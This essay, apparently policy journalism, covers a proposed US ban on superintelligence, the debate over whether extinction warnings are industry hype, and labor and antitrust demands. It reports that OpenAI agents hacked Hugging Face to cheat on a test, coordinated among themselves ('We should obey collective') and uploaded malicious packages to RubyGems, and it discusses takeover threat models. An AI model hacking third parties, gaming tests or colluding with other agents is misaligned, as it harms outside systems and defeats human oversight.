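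On September 3, Sanders's office announced the proposed ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, saying the aim was to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control." The press release quotes messages between OpenAI's agents during the Hugging Face incident, including "We should obey collective," and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover the breach. It also discusses the new viruses and the possibility of bioweapons that kill tens of millions of people.

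| Text | Dangers, in order | Who is to blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| March bill, list of warnings | Mainly jobs, then surveillance, extinction and a giant data center | Executives, through their own predictions and fortunes | Moratorium on data centers |
| Wall Street Journal essay | Jobs, relationships, privacy, democracy, electricity and the environment, extinction | Billionaires and the industry's political spending | Moratorium on data centers |
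| April essay in The Nation | Oligarchy, jobs, isolation, privacy, war, the environment, loss of human control | Four named billionaires who want "more wealth and power" | None, only questions |
| September press release | Loss of control, hacking by AI, bioweapons | "Big Tech oligarchs" and companies that ignored their own promises | Permanent ban, pause and new federal agency |

The order of a list is weak evidence of what its author cares about, because a writer may put the worst item last. The omissions in the September press release are stronger evidence, since it contains nothing about jobs, electricity bills, surveillance or children. It still has an anti-corporate frame, but unlike the March bill, it does not tie extinction to labor or present harms.

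Sanders was still interested in jobs and wealth. In June he had introduced a separate bill to give the public a share of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax on their stock. He had addressed extinction and economic harm in one bill in March, but by September he was handling them in separate bills, so whether he links the two depends on which text one reads.

The September press release also says that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises. That is a little too sweeping, because OpenAI had slowed the release of its Astra model in early August. It then released the model on September 3, the day Sanders announced the ban. Axios reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can equal human reasoning.

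### What the September bill would ban

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of their plan, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. They also included any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. If Brockman was right about Astra, the "match or exceed" wording could have outlawed a product already on sale.

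The definition was narrower when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a system would now have to beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. "Human performance" is still ambiguous, because a system could beat an average person at most tasks long before it beat the best experts.

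Casar described superintelligence differently in a television interview excerpted by Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, calling it AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off." But the bill would also ban a system that outperformed people and still obeyed them. Its ban would be permanent, whereas the statement by Hinton and Bengio that Sanders quoted in March proposed a prohibition that would end once scientists and the public were satisfied. Defenders of the stricter version can argue that nobody yet knows how to prove that a superintelligence is under control, and that waiting for evidence of lost control could mean acting too late.

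The ban also covers what the lawmakers call "superintelligence precursor characteristics." According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign for regulators. The difference matters because existing chatbots can already deceive people, and a literal ban on every system with that capacity would cover systems far short of superintelligence.

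Less powerful systems would face a pause instead of a ban if their training takes 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need almost four months to do that many. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as engineers learn to build more capable systems with the same amount of computing.

The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The March moratorium would have lasted until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended it. The September version would be easier to end because officials could do it without another vote, but it has no deadline, so a president could prolong it for years by leaving posts empty.

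After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the removal of those abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built anyway. This is close to the licensing that people who blame corporate competition for the risk tend to favor.

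A company that broke the ban or the pause would face the "corporate death penalty," meaning forced dissolution, and a person could get up to 20 years in prison. Sanders's office compared this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Limited liability does not protect executives from prison, so the possibility of prison could deter people whom a lawsuit would not.

Although Sanders blames oligarchs, his ban applies to any "person or entity," not only to for-profit companies. The ban fits the view that a superintelligence would be dangerous whoever owned it, and it contains none of the March conditions about sharing wealth.

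The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Sanders responded to similar worries about China by telling the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative," negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Cold War example shows that rivals can limit weapons they both already have. It is less useful for working out how to verify that nobody is training a forbidden model, which may be harder to detect than a missile.

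### Where other Democrats differ

Casar started from economics, as Sanders did. In an interview earlier in 2026, he said that Democrats were "in the wilderness" on AI and should become "AI populists" who stand with working people. *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* (Dahlkamp and Brugger, 2026) quotes his reason: AI would multiply the fortunes of a handful of very rich people and leave millions of other Americans "poorer, less safe and less free."

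By August, Casar was putting safety first. In *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), his office published a letter from a group of House members asking Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The members wrote first about the risk that advanced models pose to Americans' safety and security, and then about millions of displaced workers. In September, Casar argued for the ban by saying that the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck," even though superintelligence could cost American lives.

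Ocasio-Cortez's reasons for the March bill were quite different from those in its findings. She talked about immigration agents using AI to surveil Americans, social media users making sexual deepfakes of women and children, and data centers driving up electric bills. All of that had already happened, and she blamed the lack of federal law. She also called for a framework to deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society," but this sounds more like damage to society than human extinction. Her other main AI proposal, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims of deepfake abuse sue. It had passed the Senate but not the House when she announced the moratorium.

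Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive whose California district includes much of Silicon Valley, agrees with Sanders about who is to blame. At the Stanford event he described a "new gilded age" run by technology billionaires who think they would have been heroic conquerors in another era. But unlike Sanders, he opposed the moratorium and wanted to "steer" AI instead. He proposed that data centers keep growing under what he called a "Singapore model," which emphasizes renewable energy and efficient water use, and he offered seven principles to stop a few people from capturing the wealth.

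Steering is a plausible answer to high electricity bills and unequal wealth, but a weaker one to a system that nobody can control. Khanna seems to have seen the need for more. On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, he called for an urgent agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards," though not for a ban.

Democratic governors with national ambitions chose more moderate measures that month. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI. Gavin Newsom of California signed an order to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies.

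### Where the bills stand

Neither of Sanders's bills has had a realistic chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. He was the only sponsor of the moratorium bill when he introduced it, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reported that Ocasio-Cortez was expected to introduce a companion bill in the House. Casar was the House sponsor of the superintelligence ban, which did not yet have a bill number when he and Sanders presented it on September 23.

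In contrast, President Trump had told the United Nations General Assembly the day before that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Some employees of the companies the ban would restrain have endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Their support makes it harder to dismiss the ban as the work of people who don't understand the technology, but the views of a few employees who chose to sign a statement don't show what most of their colleagues think.

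Some people who share Sanders's concern did not endorse his bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the two lawmakers deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary." Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

Sanders also sought allies on the right. He spoke on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. Participants included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who also opposes the spread of data centers. Casar called for an end to the AI arms race at the same conference, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

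Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, and took this as a sign that he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. He may be right, but his bill is not evidence that this audience exists. He has also been trying to influence the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026).

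In Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, published on October 1, 2026, Casar urged all Democrats to refuse donations from AI billionaires. He said progressives were having some success in making a leading AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, "as toxic as AIPAC," the pro-Israel lobbying group. He had begun this campaign in August, when Common Dreams reported him telling MS NOW that Democrats should be entirely on the side of vulnerable workers, children and people exposed to mass surveillance. The same week, he presented a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI.

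## The argument that extinction warnings are industry hype

Sanders relies heavily on warnings from people who build AI. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned of human extinction, Common Dreams quoted Sanders as saying that the builders themselves "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity." Others on the left think the builders are the least credible source. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a post by the British socialist writer Richard Seymour, who called the danger "100 percent bullshit" and a PR game that people in the technology industry have played for more than a decade.

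People who call extinction warnings hype usually make three claims at once:

- AI systems cannot do what the warnings assume.
- Companies profit from frightening people about their products.
- Anyone who accepts the industry's account of AI's power lets the industry set the terms of the debate.

The claim that companies profit from extinction warnings and the claim that the warnings are false need separate evidence. A company could, for example, profit from a true warning or lose money because of a false one.

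### The case for calling it hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype." In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour applies the term to Anthropic's researchers. The argument is that a machine that could kill everyone must be extraordinarily powerful, so people who warn about it are also telling investors that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves enormous sums.

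Seymour is more careful in the essay than in his post, and doesn't doubt that the researchers believe what they say. In his account, fear has justified building AI since 2015, when OpenAI's founders set out to compete with DeepMind on the reasoning that if conscientious people didn't build the dangerous machine, worse people would. A warning about the danger then becomes a reason to fund the right company rather than to stop. This version of the argument is harder to refute because it doesn't require anyone to be lying.

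The best-known book making this argument is *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute. It begins with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked guests for their "p(doom)," or probability of doom. Answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact," and suspect that powerful people like the estimates because they can imagine themselves saving humanity. In a 2026 BBC interview quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender described the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power."

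Truthout's *AI Hype Is the Product and Everyone’s Buying It* reports that by the middle of 2024, venture capital firms were putting $27.1 billion a quarter, nearly half of all their investments, into AI and machine-learning companies. That much funding gives a start-up a reason to exaggerate what its product can do, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction brings in more money than talk of curing cancer.

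Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopoly, accepts that AI may well cause a crisis. But in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer expects a financial crisis caused by people overestimating AI.

### "Autocomplete" and the Riemann hypothesis

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Bender and her co-authors compared this to a parrot because the model learns which words go together without learning what they refer to. Drawing on the same idea, Scherer says that a machine built to produce plausible text will always make things up. He says agents will not fix this because they are only language models connected to each other or to other software, and they tend to repeat and amplify errors instead of catching them.

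Results from late 2026 have made those conclusions out of date. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude. He guided the approach at first but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

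Lean rejects a proof that contains even one bad step, so a system that strung symbols together with no regard for truth would not get 17 million lines accepted. Scherer is right that a model's unchecked text can be wrong, but connecting a model to software that rejects errors can give a very reliable result. This helps less in law or medicine, where no program can check every step, so his warning about relying on chatbots to make policy still has some force.

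Writing in Transformer months before the Riemann proof, Dan Kagan-Kans identified the weak point in the parrot argument. Bender holds that training on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning." Kagan-Kans replies that this is closer to a philosophical definition than a description of what the systems do, since no improvement could count against it. The proof therefore doesn't refute her claim, but the claim also can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do next year, because a model may not need to understand meaning to succeed at a task, just as a chess program can win without knowing what a king is.

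He compares the claim that "AI just predicts the next word" to the old argument that carbon dioxide can't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. In both cases, someone makes a mechanism sound small and treats that as proof that its effects are small. The description of AI is dated too, because companies now also train models to give answers that people prefer and to work through problems step by step.

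Forecasts based on the autocomplete view have done badly. In fall 2025 the left-wing magazine N+1 predicted that AI's progress, "already slowing," would stall. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Anthropic's newest public model had set a record and exceeded the earlier trend.

Seymour makes a different argument about capability. He writes that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals. It is a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it and does not persist between uses. Researchers may say that it "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but he argues that they are wrong to treat that description as a real cause that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

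This is a fair description of a model alone on a server, but not of an agent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is himself skeptical of superintelligence, explains that an agent relies on an ordinary program that sends the model a goal and the current state of things, carries out whatever the model suggests, records what happened and asks again. The program supplies the persistence that the model lacks. A system can also cause harm without wanting anything, as when a thermostat overheats a house. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to help themselves cheat on a test, and the effect on Hugging Face was the same whether or not they "really" had that aim. Seymour can still say that cheating on a test is a long way from a lasting aim to survive or take power, and the incident doesn't show that any model has such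 an aim.

### Productivity and the financial bubble

Scherer also argues that AI isn't making anyone more productive. He says it has produced no measurable economy-wide improvement, that the vast majority of companies see no return on their spending, and that programmers in one 2025 study worked 19 percent more slowly with AI while believing it had sped them up by about as much.

That last finding no longer reflects what the tools can do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in about three and a half months and spent around $120,000 on AI to do it. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that the engineer who did most of that work, with a team's backing, estimated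 it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

These are only two projects, and rewriting existing software suits AI unusually well because the old version shows what the new one should do. They are strong evidence that AI can speed up skilled programmers, but they are a poor guide to the average company, and a few good projects can't establish whether a whole economy has become more productive.

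Scherer makes a stronger case about what he calls "AI-washing," in which companies that overhired during the pandemic blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Some managers do replace workers with AI that can't do the work, though Kagan-Kans finds that idea absurd. Scherer notes that some companies quietly rehired the people they had fired.

His bubble argument begins with how much money depends on AI. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the S&P 500. Big technology companies were expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and they borrowed more and more of it, often from lightly regulated private lenders. The leading developers were losing billions of dollars a year. A crash would hurt ordinary workers through their retirement accounts.

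Little of this depends on AI being weak. Scherer points out that many data-center loans come due within a few years, so a crash could happen even if AI eventually transforms the economy. A company that must repay a loan in 2029 will go bankrupt if the revenue doesn't arrive until 2032. The internet changed the economy, but its investors still lost fortunes when the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. Better AI might not help the lenders, either. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year, which benefits customers but could hurt lenders who expected prices to hold.

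Scherer may be right about the bubble and wrong about the technology. His title presents the bubble and the apocalypse as alternatives, but a country could have a stock market crash and still face dangerous AI afterward. Kagan-Kans thinks a crash is entirely possible but probably wouldn't stop AI development. He also worries that people who believe AI is fake will conclude that all they need to do is wait for the bubble to burst. This doesn't fit Scherer, who wants policymakers to act now, but it does fit N+1's forecast.

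### Why capability does not give a probability of extinction

The Riemann proof makes it much harder to argue that AI will never exceed people at difficult mental work. But several other things have to happen before a superintelligence kills everyone, and a proof about prime numbers is poor evidence about most of them. Here are two imaginary readers who are both certain that somebody will build superintelligence. The percentages are invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

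| Step | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds superintelligence | 100% | 100% |
| It pursues something that conflicts with human survival | 30% | 80% |
| People fail to stop it | 30% | 80% |
| It kills everyone, and not only some people | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of extinction (the steps multiplied) | 3.6% | 51% |

If the first reader had thought superintelligence was only 50 percent likely before the proof, their estimate of the chance of extinction would have risen from 1.8 to 3.6 percent. That doubling ought to worry anybody, but 3.6 percent is still far below 51 percent. The remaining disagreement is about control and motives, which better mathematics from Claude won't resolve.

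Mathematics is also unusually well suited to machines, because Lean can immediately check whether a step is right. A system trying to overpower humanity would get no such feedback, and a failed attempt might alert its opponents. In a post that Phillips quotes, the left-wing magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI would kill everyone: "What's the mechanism?" Showing that AI is clever doesn't answer this reasonable question.

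Computer hacking is closer to the kind of skill that would matter. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, quotes Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as saying that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." Newport, writing about the same summer's hacks, does not believe that agents of this kind can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven. He wrote that two months before the Riemann proof. The proof weakens his case but does not refute it, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still poor at other things.

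Bender and Hanna are therefore right that informed people's estimates of p(doom), which range from 0 to 90 percent, don't come from a shared body of data. But nobody has measured a near-zero chance of extinction either, so Bender and Hanna need a separate argument for their confidence that the danger is a fantasy. The argument that language models are "stochastic parrots" has become weak.

### Which executives warn and which dismiss the danger

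The biggest sellers of AI have mostly not talked about extinction, although they would be expected to talk about it the most if such talk sold AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped." Nvidia sells most of the chips for training large models, and its value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work."

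Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. He evidently expected fear of AI to bring regulation rather than customers.

A defender of the hype theory can answer that it applies to young companies competing for money and talent, and that giants like Microsoft never needed to warn of extinction. Sam Altman's record fits this fairly well. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." By late 2023, when OpenAI had a hit product and lawmakers were paying attention, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. His 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence named only one specific drawback, upheaval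 in the job market.

Altman might have used fear while it was useful and dropped it when it became a liability. He might also have become less afraid, or more cautious about what he said in public. Then, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports, he and other OpenAI leaders began in early September 2026 to describe AI as entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control. This was a bad time for OpenAI to strengthen the case for a ban on superintelligence, because Sanders announced his within days of those statements.

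Axios also reports a more specific suspicion, that the companies want regulation designed to suit the leading firms. That would be rational, but in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on developers of the largest models. They may want weak rules that keep out competitors while resisting strong ones. If so, critics can test the companies' sincerity by looking at which bills they support.

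The way the summer's hacks became public is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI companies use danger as advertising. Futrelle, who thinks there are probably more such incidents, writes that Reuters first reported an attack by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki. Outside researchers uncovered another on RubyGems, a widely used code repository, where the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages. OpenAI confirmed that attack and called the agents' actions "benign." A company that wanted to advertise how dangerous its AI was would have announced the attacks itself, and would not have played one down.

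### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Sanders seized on, anticipated the charge of hype. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said executives and senior researchers choose more sensible-sounding words for the press than they use in private.

Coxon also gave up money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and had presumably kept their stock. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might benefit if fear raised the value of every leading AI company. But he had just accused both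 OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives."

Coxon's decision to give up stock options is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, because he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, although he feared it would have to. It is weaker still as evidence about extinction, since people have made much greater sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false.

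Two colleagues who kept their jobs backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent and admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Seymour thinks Anthropic approved of such statements. It may have, and Hubinger did add that the company was trying its best. Even so, saying publicly that it has no plan for controlling its product is unlikely to help the company sell it to hospitals or banks.

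A third researcher, Samuel Marks, gives Seymour's side its strongest support, because his account of developers' reasoning almost exactly matches the one Seymour had already given. Asked in effect why people keep building something they fear, Marks cited "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise do it.

### What a motive can show

The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. His argument has some merit, because people who think superintelligence is impossible rarely take jobs building it, so a poll of those who do partly reflects who chose that work.

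An unreliable warning doesn't make a danger less likely. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that some danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain would warn about it 80 percent of the time if it were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so that expert's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 17 percent. A salesman who profits from fear would give the warning 80 percent of the time in either case, so his warning should leave the estimate at 5 percent.

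But the reader has no reason to go below 5 percent, which is what people do when they conclude that a danger must be fake because a company is talking about it. Likewise, Huang sells the chips and would probably call AI harmless whether or not it was, so his comparison with microwaves shouldn't reassure anyone.

Phillips's main reply in Jacobin is that readers who discount everyone with something to sell should give more weight to the people who are left. He grants that suspicion is reasonable after cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that past predictions of doom, such as black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, came to nothing. But he says the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" is not that wolves don't exist. He points to independent academics; the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about the danger to banking systems; and the British government's AI Security Institute,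 which now concentrates on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

The people Phillips cites have no AI shares to promote, so their warnings answer the charge that the industry invented the whole subject. But some of them are warning about something much smaller than extinction. Phillips accepts that a central banker's fear of an attack on payment systems is not evidence that AI will kill everyone. He argues only that a reader can doubt extinction and still expect far greater dangers than the critics of criti-hype admit.

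### Who sets the terms of the debate

Scherer's final reason for rejecting the hype is strategic. He says that politicians who accept that AI is about to transform the world can then argue only about the consequences, which favors the industry. His example is a report by the staff of Sanders, one of the industry's fiercest opponents, which estimated that AI could replace up to 97 million jobs. The staff based the figure mainly on answers from ChatGPT, one of the industry's own products, about which occupations were most vulnerable.

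But Scherer concedes that accepting the premise would make sense if it were true, so his point about strategy depends on his view of what AI can do, which has held up badly. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" has the same limitation, because hype means exaggeration. An accurate description of a powerful system isn't criti-hype, even if the company that built the system welcomes it.

The premise also doesn't settle what to do. President Trump and Sanders both expect superintelligence to be enormously powerful, but Trump concludes that the United States has to win the race to build it, while Sanders concludes that nobody should build it and that executives who try should go to prison. It is hard to see Sanders's proposal as accepting the industry's terms. To support building something that could kill everyone, a person also has to believe that somebody worse will build it otherwise. Seymour's criticism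 is strongest against that belief, which is very convenient for the companies. Because the belief is about rivals, treaties and enforcement, a critic can attack it while accepting everything that Claude has done in mathematics.

### What survives of the hype critique

The critique is strongest where it doesn't depend on AI being weak, because critics who rely entirely on AI's failure have little left to argue if it succeeds. Even if AI is powerful, investors may lose their money, a researcher's 10 percent estimate is a personal judgment, and a company that says it must build a dangerous machine before its rivals do has to justify that. Blix reaches a similar position from the left in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. He writes that calling something hype is a technical claim about whether it works, and that if all the hype vanished, "hardly any problem would be solved," because the trouble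 lies in the political projects that AI serves. A surveillance system that works perfectly, for example, is worse for the people being watched than one that doesn't.

Newport doubts that AI will cause extinction but still wants companies to stop developing one kind of agent, which he blames for the summer's hacks. These agents have hacking tools and few safety checks, use a model without its usual guardrails, and run unsupervised for long periods. He supports a boycott and perhaps action by Congress. Ordinary coding agents don't worry him, and he cites an OpenAI scan of tens of millions of records that found no serious incidents. Readers who distrust the company's warnings should presumably be cautious about that finding too.

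Newport also says that stopping would cost the companies almost nothing, and suspects that they persist out of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. If he is right, the sales pitch that Seymour describes and the race for profit that Lovely describes explain less than they seem to. But customers pay for agents that can work longer with less supervision, as the 11-day rewrite of Bun suggests, and every such improvement makes these agents a little more like the ones that Newport wants to stop.

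## Labor and anti-monopoly demands, and whether they reduce catastrophic risk

Some critics of the AI companies try to avoid the argument about extinction by saying that people should fight the companies' power because it does damage whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. If they are right, unions, antitrust lawyers and AI-safety advocates could support the same laws without first agreeing on what AI will be able to do. But those laws differ greatly in how much they would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and some versions could increase it.

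### The case for fighting the companies either way

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. Software that screens job applicants, for example, may reject people for no reason if it works badly, but even when it works well, the employer learns far more about applicants than they can learn about the employer. Either way, applicants usually can't see how the software judged them or contest the result.

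AI Now also explains why so few companies dominate the field. From about 2012, researchers found that they could greatly improve their systems just by using more data and computing power. The largest technology firms had the most of both, so hardly anyone else could afford the method that worked best. Newer companies still depend on those firms. Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. AI Now's claims that AI had no profitable uses in sight and often failed at basic tasks have held up poorly, but its argument about dependence doesn't rely on them.

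In their 2023 reply to the extinction statement, Lazar and colleagues worried about who would write the rules. They argued that regulation designed for a future rogue AI would strengthen the leading companies, whose executives wanted both to profit from bringing people fire and to "be trusted as the firefighters." They asked why anyone should trust governments to handle future AI if those governments would not deal with the AI that already exists. They wanted institutions that would reduce today's harms and be ready for later ones. They also asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building "god-like AI."

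Lazar and colleagues put present harms first partly because they thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was a long way off. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to maintain now that Hubinger and Coxon, who have both worked on AI at Anthropic, talk about a timeline of ten years or less.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, says it takes long-term risks seriously. But in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object to the arithmetic that some longtermists use. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, and AI has a 1 percent chance of preventing all of those lives, the expected loss is 100 billion lives, which outweighs anything that could happen to the 8 billion people alive now. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the 1 percent is only somebody's opinion, and that a human rights violation has no comparable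 number to weigh against the expected loss.

Müller and Spielkamp also describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with a threat to humanity's existence. They consider this about as plausible as a rogue AI and complain that longtermists give it far less attention.

Their objection to the arithmetic works against people who count future generations, but it is much weaker against someone who counts only the living, since a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people is still an expected loss of 80 million lives. They also object that people treat superintelligence as inevitable when it is a policy choice. Sanders presumably agrees, since he wants to ban it.

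A 2023 essay in The Nation went further and called Silicon Valley, not AI, the existential risk. It questioned why anyone should worry about a far-off superintelligence when the people who would build it are already making surveillance tools and weapons. But the same people could do both. AI Now's position is easier to defend, because it gives people a reason to act while they are still unsure about extinction. However, it doesn't specify which law to pass, and a law could greatly reduce the companies' power without affecting the most dangerous research.

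### What each demand would change

The table gives rough judgments about five common demands. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Demand | Present harms | Concentration of power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center limits | Lower local costs | May help companies that already own data centers | Somewhat lower if the limits are national |
| Bargaining rights over AI | Much lower for workers with a union | Some power moves to workers | Nearly unchanged, except through staff at AI companies |
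| Incident reporting and liability | Faster fixes and more compensation | Little change | Lower, mainly because of earlier warnings |
| Antitrust | Possibly lower prices and less tracking | Much lower | Higher or lower, depending on what the courts split up |
| Public ownership of AI stock | More money for the public | Power moves from investors to the government | Lower if officials use their votes to slow companies down |

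Opponents of data centers have had the most success so far. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders's New, Necessary, Bold Act* described communities across the country, some in Republican states, that were delaying or blocking construction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reported that voters sided against data centers in nearly all local ballot measures on November 3, 2026.

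A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise, the water use and the strain on its power grid. But the company may build in the next county, and the world will then have just as many AI chips. A national limit would do more to slow the growth of computing power, though companies could still build abroad or shift existing machines to training. For example, a company that trains models on a quarter of its computers and serves customers with the rest could quadruple its training without a new building. It would have to turn all its customers away, which its investors would strongly oppose. A shortage would also make existing data centers more valuable, and the largest companies own many of them.

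### Contracts, refusals and incident reports

Bargaining rights matter most to people who already work alongside AI. In July 2026, the American Federation of Teachers adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a resolution supporting workers' right to negotiate over which AI systems an employer buys and how it uses them. The resolution also supports workers' right to refuse unsafe or untested systems without punishment. In Washington state, language from 25 years ago prevents public employees from bargaining over new technology at all. The state's labor council called for an exception for AI in its *Resolution in Favor of Artificial Intelligence Tools that Supplement Workers* (2026).

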